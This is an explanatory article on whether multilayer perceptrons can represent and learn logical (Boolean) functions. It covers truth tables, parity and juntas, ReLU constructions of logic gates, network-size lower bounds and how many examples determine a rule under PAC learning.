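# Can large multilayer perceptrons learn logical functions from data, and at what cost in examples, computation and interpretability?

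## Logical functions, multilayer perceptrons and the argument that size can replace explicit logic

A Boolean function, or logical function, is a rule that assigns true or false to every combination of n true/false inputs. Digital circuits, database queries and eligibility checks all use such rules, and programmers usually write them with explicit operations such as "and", "or" and "not". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network, instead consists of layers of weighted sums and a fixed nonlinear function, with no logical operations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The argument from size is that if a large enough network can learn any rule this way, nobody needs to write the logic down. Versions of this argument go back to the 1980s, and it combines several questions that need separate answers.

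### Boolean functions

Two inputs allow four combinations, so a truth table with four rows settles a two-input function completely.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| true | true | true | true | false |

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one input is true. Marcus (2001), in the chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, illustrates OR with a school that closes if there is a blizzard or a power outage, and XOR with being allowed the cake or the ice cream but not both.

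A truth table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows. The output in each row can be true or false, so there are 16 possible functions of two inputs, 256 of three and more than four billion of five. With 20 inputs, the table has just over a million rows. Learning a rule from examples therefore means seeing some of the rows and correctly predicting the outputs of the rest.

Parity extends XOR to more inputs: it is true when an odd number of chosen inputs are true, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. In sparse parity, only k of the n inputs affect the answer, and the learner does not know which. A function that depends on only k of its n inputs is called a k-junta, a term from the study of voting. In the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) treat the inputs as voters and the output as the winning candidate, so a "dictator" function copies one voter, and in a junta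 a small group decides the election. The parity of three inputs and the AND of three inputs are both 3-juntas, but learning one is very different from learning the other.

Another way to write a Boolean function is as a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of several ANDs, where each AND joins inputs or their negations. XOR in this form is (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). Any truth table can be converted to DNF by writing one AND for each true row and joining the ANDs with ORs. Explicit logic can therefore express every Boolean function, but the DNF formula can be very long. For the parity of 20 inputs, half the rows are true and no two of them can be combined into a shorter AND, so the formula needs 524,288 ANDs.

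### Networks, gradient descent and held-out examples

An MLP passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Today this function is commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Older networks used a hard threshold or a smooth S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

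The weights determine which function the network computes. Marcus shows this with a single output unit that turns on when its total weighted input reaches 1, where true inputs have the value 1 and false inputs 0. If both weights are 1, either input alone can turn the unit on, so it computes OR. If both weights are 0.5, both inputs must be true, so it computes AND. No pair of weights makes the unit compute XOR, which needs a hidden layer.

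Nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and measures the error on an example, such as the squared difference between the output and the correct label. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a simple output unit the change is

learning rate × (target − output) × input.

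With a learning rate of 0.1, a target of 1, an output of 0.6 and an input of 1, the weight rises by 0.04. If the input is 0, its weight does not change. Hidden units have no targets, so backpropagation calculates an error for each one from the errors of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those errors by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this procedure to random batches of examples. Because the method follows only local slopes, it can stall where no small step helps, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

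Success on the training examples shows little, because a large network can store them. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test. An early case is Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network for family relations, which Marcus describes. It covered 24 people in two family trees of identical shape and 12 relations such as "mother" and "uncle", which yield 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, twice, from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people, but the test was tiny, and every held-out fact was closely related to facts in the training set. The result doesn't show how the network would have done with 50 training facts, or with a third family.

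### Functions as sums of parities

Much of the theory of learning Boolean functions depends on representing true as −1 and false as +1. XOR then becomes multiplication, since x₁x₂ equals −1 only when exactly one of the two inputs is −1, and the parity of any set of inputs is their product. The Fourier expansion of a Boolean function expresses it as a weighted sum of such products.

AND makes a good example. Under this coding it is the maximum of its two inputs, which is also an early example in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014). The expression ((1 − x₁)/2) × ((1 − x₂)/2) equals 1 when both inputs are −1, and 0 on the other three rows. AND has the value +1 everywhere except on that one row, where it falls by 2. Hence

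AND(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 2 × ((1 − x₁)/2) × ((1 − x₂)/2) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

When x₁ = −1 (true) and x₂ = +1 (false), the sum is ½ − ½ + ½ + ½ = 1 (false), which matches that row of the truth table.

The same construction, one term per row of the truth table, works for any function. No squares appear, because the square of −1 or +1 is 1. Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, states the general theorem that every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one expansion of this kind.

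Each coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function multiplied by a parity, so it measures how often the two agree. AND agrees with x₁ on three of the four rows, which gives a coefficient of ½, and with XOR on only one, which gives −½. For any Boolean function, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and O'Donnell and Tan treat each square as the function's weight on the corresponding parity.

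The degree of a function is the size of the largest parity with a nonzero coefficient in its expansion. AND and XOR of two inputs both have degree 2, but the top term carries all of XOR's weight and only a quarter of AND's. The majority vote of three inputs, ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, has degree 3, yet three quarters of its weight lies on single inputs. Each input alone matches the answer three times in four, which gives a learner somewhere to start. With the parity of three inputs, each single input and each pair matches the answer only half the time, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all input combinations. A learner that has found two of the three relevant inputs therefore does no better than one that has found none, which is why parity is the standard hard case.

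A k-junta has low degree when k is small. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) gives constants degree 0, dictators degree 1 and k-juntas degree k, though k is strictly an upper limit. For example, the function that is true when three inputs are not all equal depends on all three but has degree 2. Degree also depends on the arithmetic used. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, any parity is a sum of its inputs and has degree 1. In the Fourier expansion, the parity of 20 inputs has degree 20, the highest possible for a function of 20 inputs.

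### From logical neurons to trained networks

The idea that networks can carry out logic is older than the idea that they can learn it. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the firing of a neuron as the truth of a proposition and built nets from parts for delay, OR, AND and AND-NOT. They proved that such nets can realise any logical expression that is false when all its elementary parts are false. The restriction is needed because a neuron without input does not fire. Their nets do not learn, because they assumed that a net's structure stays the same over time. Later networks had adjustable weights, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without a hidden layer cannot represent functions such as XOR, and by Marcus's account early work on such networks virtually died out. David Rumelhart, Hinton and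 Ronald Williams revived it in 1986 with backpropagation, which could train hidden layers. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, attributes the advance to a single change, the replacement of the hard threshold by a smooth curve, which made it possible to use calculus. By 1990 the philosopher Paul Churchland was calling MLPs "universal function approximators".

### The premises

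Set out in steps, the argument from size runs as follows.

1. A large MLP can represent the rule: some setting of its weights computes it.
2. An affordable number of examples determines the rule, so that no seriously different rule fits them all.
3. Training finds a suitable setting of the weights at an affordable cost in computation.
4. What training finds holds beyond the examples, on inputs that the network has not met.

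Hence explicit logical operations are unnecessary. Anyone who means to rely on the result needs a practical premise as well.

5. When the network makes errors, people can find them and fix them.

None of these premises follows from the others. The theorems behind Churchland's phrase concern premise 1, that a suitable network exists. Marcus points out that they guarantee some network for each function, perhaps a different one each time, but don't guarantee that a given network can learn the function from a realistic number of examples. For example, a network with one hidden unit for every true row of a truth table represents the function perfectly. But it only stores a copy of the table, and if some rows are missing from the examples, nothing in the network determines how to fill them in.

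The word "affordable" also makes premises 2 and 3, about examples and computation, claims about quantities that depend on the rule. The argument can therefore succeed for the AND of three inputs but fail for the parity of many inputs. The same network also has to satisfy all the premises. A size that guarantees the network can represent the rule is no use if training at that size takes too many examples or too much computation.

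### Connectionism and soft constraints

Smolensky made one of the most careful versions of the argument while defending connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple numerical units. Most artificial intelligence systems at the time consisted of handwritten symbolic rules. Connectionists complained that these systems were brittle, and that writing expert knowledge as rules was impractical in domains such as common sense. Many networks did not need handwritten rules because, in Smolensky's phrase, they "program themselves".

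The networks acquire a set of soft constraints. A positive connection from unit a to unit b means that if a is active then b should be too, unless other connections outweigh it. Unlike a rule such as "if p then q", a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, only in combination with all the others. Smolensky wrote that "the role of logical inference is played by statistical inference."

The best illustration is a network that Mary Riley and Smolensky built to answer questions about a small electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one resistance goes up. Some units stood for features of the circuit's state, such as a rise or fall in the current. Others stood for combinations of features that the laws of physics allow. No unit encoded Ohm's law, yet given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably settled on the right answer, "as though the model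 had those laws written down inside it". Given contradictory information, it satisfied as many of the constraints as it could, whereas in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

This is good evidence that a system's behaviour can follow a rule that is not explicitly stated anywhere in the system. In the argument from size, it supports only premise 1, which concerns representation. Riley and Smolensky put the expertise in by hand, so the network learned nothing from examples. The network was also not an MLP, because its units behaved randomly to a controlled degree and activity ran along its connections in both directions.

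Smolensky called it "far from clear" whether connectionist models have the power for high-level cognitive tasks, and still saw a use for explicit rules. Many people can share such rules, check that a conclusion follows from them, and apply them even as novices without experience of the subject. For mathematical proof, Smolensky imagined a combined system in which an intuitive part proposes steps and a rule interpreter verifies them. Marcus quotes David Touretzky and Hinton, who held a similar view at the time. They thought connection strengths could handle much that seems to need rules, but that deliberate reasoning still used explicit ones, as when a speller applies "i before e except after c". Rumelhart and James McClelland went further and presented their model of the English past tense as a distinct alternative to explicit rules.

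Smolensky is closer to opposing premise 5, on finding and fixing errors, than to supporting it. Any one state of the network belongs to a large causal system, so a failure cannot generally be traced to a single state or component. Learning procedures avoid this problem by spreading responsibility for the error over all the weights, so the natural way to correct a network is to train it more. But training on correct new examples can temporarily spoil answers the network already had right. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model offers an explanation of why children who once said "went" start to say "goed". The connections that produced "went" worked when the vocabulary was small and mostly irregular, and they stop working once many regular verbs pull the same weights towards "-ed". Further practice restores the correct form.

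### Training as a search for programs

By early 2026, a more ambitious version of the argument was common among researchers at AI laboratories and in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. According to this version, deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) succeeds because it amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from small pieces, each of which acts on only a few inputs. The standard example is a Boolean circuit, made of gates that take two or three bits each. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece with access to every input at once could just be a lookup table.

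The ideal behind the thesis is Solomonoff induction, a theory of learning from the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff's learner considers all programs that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this exactly, and known approximations take exponential time. The thesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs with much less computation, helped by simplicity bias, which is networks' tendency to learn simple functions among those that fit the training data.

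If that is right, it supports the argument from size more than the approximation theorems can. A network of moderate size can imitate any Boolean circuit of moderate size, so it can represent the functions those circuits compute. A preference for short programs would also let the network learn a lot from a modest number of examples, and would explain why the result carries over to new inputs. Premise 3, that training finds such programs with a practical amount of resources, has the least support.

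The direct evidence that networks can learn algorithms comes from studies of their internal workings. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported on a small network trained on addition modulo 113, a kind of clock arithmetic. It first memorised its training sums and only much later began to get the held-out sums right. They found from its weights that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a detector for cars back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Both networks learned these algorithms from data, but neither is a plain MLP, and such clear results are rare.

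Defenders of the thesis concede this and two larger gaps. First, nobody has a settled definition of a program in a space of continuous weights, where one mechanism can change gradually into another without crossing a boundary. The definition has to cover the mechanism as well as the outputs, because a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 gives the same answers as the circle method. Second, nobody has explained why a procedure that follows local slopes should find good programs when systematic search takes exponential time. So far, the thesis is a hypothesis supported by some striking examples.

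One objection from program synthesis, a field that has been generating programs automatically for about sixty years, is that all this restates a familiar view. Researchers were calling visual question answering compositional in 2016, and the objector finds it hard to see what else a network could be doing. A network is unlikely to find the largest program first, or to manage without intermediate results. The objector thinks trained networks resemble programs produced by simulated evolution, which are modular in many ways, full of odd couplings, fragile in places, and fairly simple without being the simplest available.

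According to the reply, the idea is old but is not the consensus. Many practitioners still treat networks as black boxes that approximate functions, and see no particular meaning in the weights. Even researchers who like it often know only part of the evidence, and few expect anyone to make the idea mathematically exact.

Whether the thesis is new does not affect whether it is true, but the objector's account of what networks learn does matter to the argument from size. A network that had learned a roughly correct program with unintended dependencies between its parts could satisfy premise 4 on almost every input and still fail premise 5, because a person who corrected one part might disturb several others.

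## Which logical functions a network can represent, and at what size

Premise 1 is that some setting of the weights makes the network compute the rule. This is true for every Boolean function if the network can be as large as necessary, and the construction is simple enough to check by hand. However, while some functions of 100 inputs fit in a network of about 100 units, nearly all the others need more weights than any computer could store.

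### XOR with one unit and with two

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Such a unit turns on when its weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches a threshold t, where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. To compute XOR, the unit must stay off when both inputs are false and the sum is 0, so t must be greater than 0. It must turn on when either input alone is true, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t. But then the sum with both inputs true is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit turns on when XOR is false.

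The four input combinations of a two-input function can be plotted as the corners of a square, which a threshold unit divides with a straight line. XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, so no line can separate them from the two false corners. The blog post *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* points out that a line is enough for 14 of the 16 two-input functions, all except XOR and its negation. A single unit can still separate XOR's true corners from its false ones if its activation function rises and falls repeatedly, as x·cos(x) does.

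Two hidden ReLU units are enough to compute the XOR of two binary inputs. Let s = x₁ + x₂, the number of true inputs. The hidden units compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), and the output is ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

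The course notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) write XOR as OR minus AND, which gives nearly the same network. Their version has a third hidden unit, ReLU(s − 2), which can be left out because it is 0 on all four rows.

### Exact modules for the logical operations

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives small ReLU networks that compute the basic operations exactly for any number of inputs r. As before, s is the number of true inputs.

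| Operation | ReLU module |
|---|---|
| NOT a | ReLU(1 − a) |
| AND of r inputs | ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r) |
| OR of r inputs | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
| XOR of r inputs | ReLU[ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − r + 1)] |

The OR module rises to 1 with one true input and stays there because the subtracted term cancels further growth. The AND module stays at 0 until every input is true. In the XOR module, each added term reverses the slope, so the value alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 as the number of true inputs increases. With three of four inputs true, the value is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and with all four true, it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The outer ReLU doesn't change the value, which is already 0 or 1.

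A single unit, ReLU(s − r + 1), can also compute AND, because s never exceeds r and the subtracted term is always 0. No single ReLU can compute OR. The unit's constant b must be 0 or less so that the output is 0 when every input is false, and each weight must equal 1 − b so that one true input gives 1. Two true inputs then give 2 − b, which is at least 2 instead of 1. A single threshold unit can compute OR because its output, unlike a ReLU's, never exceeds 1.

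Extra layers can replace width. With two layers, OR needs only one unit in each: ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s)). For XOR, Ghoukasian and Kratsios use a network that divides the number of true inputs by a power of two that is at least r, to get a number between 0 and 1. It then repeatedly applies a function that doubles numbers up to ½ and turns any larger x into 2 − 2x. The result is 1 if the number of true inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. If five of eight inputs are true, 5/8 becomes 3/4, then 1/2, then 1. If six are true, 6/8 becomes 1/2, then 1, then 0. Each application takes two layers, so the parity of 1,024 inputs needs 20 layers of at most two units each, whereas the module in the table needs a hidden layer of 1,024.

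### Any truth table as a network

Since every Boolean function has a DNF formula, these modules are enough to build a network for any of them. One hidden layer is enough, with a hidden unit for each row of the truth table where the function is true. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is true on four rows. One of them has x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false, and the hidden unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) equals 1 on that row and 0 on the other seven. In general, the unit for a row gives weight +1 to each input that is true there and −1 to each that is false, and its constant is 1 minus the number of true inputs in the row. The output unit adds up the hidden units and needs no OR module, because at most one hidden unit is on at a time.

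If a function is true on more than half the rows of its truth table, it takes fewer units to represent the false rows and subtract their sum from 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses this idea to prove that 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units are enough for any function of n inputs. That is 524,288 units for 20 inputs and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. The paper also gives a version with several narrower hidden layers, but it does not reduce the total number of units.

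Such a network is only a lookup table, so removing a hidden unit changes the answer on just one row. When each hidden unit represents a true row, the network outputs false for any row missing from the builder's table, even if the rule makes that row true.

Some functions need far fewer units, because one unit can cover many rows. The function "x₁ AND x₂" of 20 inputs is true on 262,144 rows, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) covers them all. For a k-junta, the table only has to list the k relevant inputs, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ hidden units are enough however many irrelevant inputs there are. A 3-junta of a million inputs needs at most four hidden units, if the builder knows which three inputs matter.

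### Why most functions need enormous networks

A counting argument proves that most functions allow no such savings. A truth table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. A network with a fixed layout and W weights, each stored in b bits, has 2^(Wb) possible settings, and each setting computes one function. To represent every function, Wb must therefore be at least 2ⁿ. With 32-bit weights, this requires at least 32,768 weights for 20 inputs, about 34 billion for 40 inputs and about 4 × 10²⁸ for 100.

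A network even slightly too small to represent every function misses most of them. If its weights hold ten bits fewer than the truth table has rows, it can compute at most one function in 1,024. This limit does not depend on what the units compute, so changing the activation function or the arrangement of layers does not remove it.

Explicit logic has much the same limit. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that most Boolean functions of n inputs need circuits with at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses this result in one of its proofs. The counting argument is therefore no reason to prefer logic to networks, since most Boolean functions have no short description of any kind, including as a program.

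The argument also doesn't identify a single hard function, which is difficult to do even for networks with one hidden layer. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (Williams, 2018) proved that some "semi-explicit" functions need a number of ReLU units that grows faster than any fixed power of n. When one of these functions outputs true, a computer given the right hint can confirm it in slightly more than polynomial time. The functions come from the theory of computation, and no one has trained a network to learn them for practical reasons.

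For some functions, the network size required depends heavily on the type of unit. *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) proves that some small ReLU networks compute Boolean functions that a network of threshold units can compute only with exponentially many units. The paper does not determine how common such ReLU networks are.

### Parity and other rules with small networks

A small network can represent a function with a complicated truth table. The truth-table construction needs 524,288 units to compute the parity of 20 inputs, but the XOR module computes it with 20 hidden units and an output unit.

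Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a matching result for inputs coded as −1 and +1. For the parity of a set S of inputs, a single hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units is enough, where |S| is the number of inputs in the set. If k of them are true, the output is

(2k + 1) − 4 ReLU(2k − 1) + 8 ReLU(2k − 3) − 12 ReLU(2k − 5) + …

This equals 1 for k = 0, 3 − 4 = −1 for k = 1, 5 − 12 + 8 = 1 for k = 2, and so on, with −1 standing for true as before. The weights also stay moderate, with the largest output weight only 4|S|. So gradient descent does not fail on parity because the network is too small, though Shoshani and Shamir go on to prove that it does fail in their setting.

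A small network can represent parity because parity depends only on how many inputs are true. For 20 inputs, that count has 21 possible values, while the truth table has more than a million rows. A layer of ReLU units can match any outputs at those 21 values with a piecewise linear function that changes slope at each one. The same method works for majority, "exactly three inputs are true", and any other function of the count.

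Many other rules have small networks because they have small circuits. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) converts a circuit into a ReLU network by replacing each gate with a small network that computes the same function. The resulting network has roughly as many units as the circuit has gates, and roughly the same shape. On a digital computer it reproduces the circuit exactly, including its behavior when a number grows too large to store. For example, the method gives networks for finding shortest paths, and their size grows with the cube of the graph's size.

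Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, do something similar for short programs with loops and if-statements. One of their programs tests whether a number is prime by multiplying every pair of candidate factors and comparing each product with the number. For any limit N, they construct a ReLU network that agrees with the program on every input up to N. The network's weights have a short description, whose length grows with the length of the program and the number of variables, but only with the logarithm of the largest value the program handles.

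These conversions make premise 1 plausible for the rules that people want, since a rule that someone can write as a short, fast program can be represented by a network of manageable size. But they don't give networks an advantage over logic in size. Parity has a huge DNF formula only because DNF is limited to two layers of gates, and a chain of 19 two-input XOR gates computes the parity of 20 inputs.

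### Universal approximation

Defenders of the argument from size often cite a different result, the universal approximation theorem. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved it in 1989, and George Cybenko proved a similar form the same year. It states that for any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and any margin of error above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped units whose output stays within that margin of the function's value for every input.

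The theorem covers infinitely many inputs and guarantees only an approximate match, whereas the Boolean constructions above cover 2ⁿ inputs and are exact. The theorem does imply a weaker version of them, because one can extend a truth table to a continuous function, approximate that function with error below ½ and round the result. But this indirect argument doesn't give the size of the network, as the constructions do.

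The theorem's most important omission is size, since it "says nothing about the width of the network" (*Feedforward Neural Networks*). The same notes give an explicit construction for functions that don't change too steeply. For a function of one input with a slope of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the construction divides the line into 20 intervals. A grid that fine over ten inputs has about ten trillion cells.

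The theorem also doesn't cover data or training, the gap Marcus pointed out. Specialists usually state this limit. Kratsios and colleagues define a network's expressive potential as what it can do "given unlimited amounts of perfect data and idealized training procedures", and Hutter's tutorial *Universality of Neural Networks* excludes learning from its scope.

The exact Boolean results do not cover inputs between 0 and 1. For XOR, the truth-table construction gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This agrees with ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂, on all four rows of the truth table, but when both inputs are ½, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios claim exactness for their modules only on Boolean inputs and assign no logical meaning to values in between. If the inputs are sensor readings, or outputs of another network that are only close to 0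 or 1, the truth table alone does not determine the network's output.

### Whether such a network contains logical operations

The XOR network is built from additions, multiplications and ReLUs, but one of its hidden units computes AND on Boolean inputs. That unit is ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the two inputs, and it equals 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. People sometimes say that a trained network does logic without containing any logical operations, which is true of this network's basic operations but not of the hidden unit they form.

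Networks can compute the same function using different operations. The truth-table version of XOR has units for "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", but none for "x₁ and x₂". The two XOR networks give the same outputs on all four rows of the truth table, so identifying the operations in each one requires looking at its weights.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's training method, MACCHIATO, works out a circuit from examples, and a compiler then translates that circuit into network weights. The compiler assigns known units to each gate, although further training can destroy this correspondence. Networks built this way show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that explicit logic is unnecessary, since the method used explicit logic to choose the weights.

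The argument from size depends on operations emerging in training without anyone specifying them. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes a very small case. A recurrent network, which carries a value from each step to the next, was trained to report whether the current input and the previous one were both true. It learned to carry the current input forward unchanged and to give each of the two inputs a weight of ⅓ in the output. The output is therefore 0, ⅓ or ⅔, and the paper rounds anything from ½ upwards to true, so the network computes AND.

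That gate depends on the rounding. With two equal weights from ¼ to just under ½, the unit still computes AND, and at ½ or a little more it computes OR. Training therefore only had to bring the weights into a range, which is easier than reaching exact values. The task was also among the easiest of its kind, because two inputs have only four combinations and a modest set of examples can include them all.

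## How many examples determine a logical function

Premise 2 is that a practical number of examples determines the rule. To set computation aside, imagine a learner with unlimited time that starts with a list of candidate functions and crosses out every one that gets an example wrong. The examples determine the rule once the remaining functions agree on all or nearly all inputs. This takes surprisingly few examples for sparse parity, but almost the whole truth table for an arbitrary function.

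### Crossing out candidates

Each label is true or false, so m labels have at most 2ᵐ possible combinations, and no learner can distinguish two functions that agree on all m examples. A learner therefore needs at least log₂ H labels to be sure of picking the right function out of H candidates. For 1,024 candidates, the minimum is ten labels, which is enough only if each label eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

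Denker and Wittner (1988) applied this reasoning to neural networks. They imagined many copies of one network, each with different weights, and grouped the copies by the Boolean function they compute. Each training example eliminates at most half of the groups on average. A network that can compute every function of n inputs has 2^(2ⁿ) groups, so it takes about 2ⁿ examples to leave only one. The truth table has only 2ⁿ rows, so at that point the network has no unseen inputs left to predict.

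Exactly half of the functions that fit the examples are true on any given row the learner has not seen, so a guess about that row is right half the time, averaged over all functions. With 20 inputs, a learner that has seen 90% of the truth table gets 95% of it right on average. Reaching 99% takes 98% of the table, or more than a million rows.

Premises 1 and 2 are therefore in tension. The more functions a network can represent, the more examples it takes to rule out the wrong ones. Denker and Wittner advised engineers to build networks no more general than necessary.

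### Allowing for some error

Identifying a function can take far more than the minimum of log₂ H labels. For example, there are 1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs that are true on exactly one row. The minimum is 20 labels, but nearly every example is labeled "false" and eliminates just one candidate, so finding the true row takes checking half the table on average. But a learner that always answers "false" is wrong on only about one row in a million, which is good enough for many purposes.

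Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for this. It has two tolerances: ε is the error rate that the user will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of drawing an unlucky set of examples and doing worse. Call a candidate bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad candidate gets a random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most H bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than H × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

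m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(H/δ).

The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a bound of the same form. For the one-row functions, with ε and δ both 1%, this bound is 1,847 examples. It holds for every function that fits the examples, so the learner can pick any of them.

It also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples and that the true rule is on the list. Without the second assumption, the general bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, a factor of 100 at 1% error. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class of candidate functions. They prove that the number of examples needed can return to order 1/ε if any two functions in the class differ on a limited number of inputs, although it still grows with that limit. Their learner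 combines the best-fitting function in the class with memorised examples, so memorising can be part of learning well.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity with 50 inputs, three of them relevant, has 19,600 candidates, one for each possible set of three, so the learner needs at least 15 labels. Random examples come close to this minimum. Any two parities disagree on half of all rows, so each example eliminates a given wrong candidate with probability ½. After 21 examples, the chance that any of the 19,599 wrong candidates survives is below 1%.

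| Inputs | Relevant inputs | Candidates | Minimum labels | Random examples enough for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 15 | 21 |
| 50 | 6 | 15,890,700 | 24 | 31 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 18 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 58 | 64 |

The truth table for 50 inputs has more than 10¹⁵ rows, but 21 of them are enough to determine the parity rule. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives the general growth rate as k log n, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number the rule depends on, so going from 50 inputs to a million adds only 43 examples. Parity is therefore hard to learn for some reason other than a shortage of information in the examples.

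But these numbers depend on the learner knowing that the rule is a parity of three inputs. If the candidates include every function of 50 inputs, 21 examples leave the output undetermined for every other combination of inputs. Examples determine a rule only relative to a list of candidates, and nobody gives an MLP such a list. Premise 2 therefore depends on something else to narrow down the possibilities, such as the network's design or how it trains.

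### A random rule on eight of 15 inputs

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested their training method, MACCHIATO, on juntas with random truth tables. In one test, eight of 15 inputs matter, and a coin flip decides the output for each of the 256 patterns those eight inputs can form. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight inputs from 15, so identifying the right eight takes about 13 bits. The 256 outputs add 256 bits, so a learner needs at least 269 labels.

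Random examples are less efficient because they repeat some patterns and miss others. The probability that 1,000 examples all miss a given pattern is (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, so about five of the 256 patterns remain unseen. The examples do identify the eight relevant inputs, because under any other choice of eight, examples that match on the chosen inputs soon have different labels. But each pattern's output was a separate coin flip, so the outputs already seen don't help predict the missing ones. Guesses for those patterns are wrong half the time, which limits average accuracy to about 99%. Seeing all 256 patterns takes about 1,570 examples on average.

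Ghoukasian and Kratsios gave their learner 1,000 examples and allowed it to use up to eight inputs at a time. It averaged 99.3% across 20 random rules, about as much as the examples allow. That limit is an average, so lucky guesses can take a set of runs slightly above it.

Irrelevant inputs add little to the number of examples needed here too. Choosing eight inputs from a million would take about 144 bits instead of 13. But each extra relevant input doubles the number of patterns, and 20 relevant inputs give more than a million. In a random rule, the output for each pattern has to be learned separately. A parity of 20 inputs avoids this because a single formula determines all the outputs.

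### The capacity of a network

For an MLP, H is hard to calculate because different weights often give the same function, and if the inputs can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many functions. Learning theory therefore replaces the logarithm of H with a measure of capacity called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

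For example, a single threshold unit with two inputs can produce all eight labellings of three corners of the square, but not all 16 labellings of the four corners, because it cannot compute XOR. Nor can it produce all 16 labellings of any other four points in the plane, so its VC dimension is 3, the same as its number of adjustable values (two weights and a threshold).

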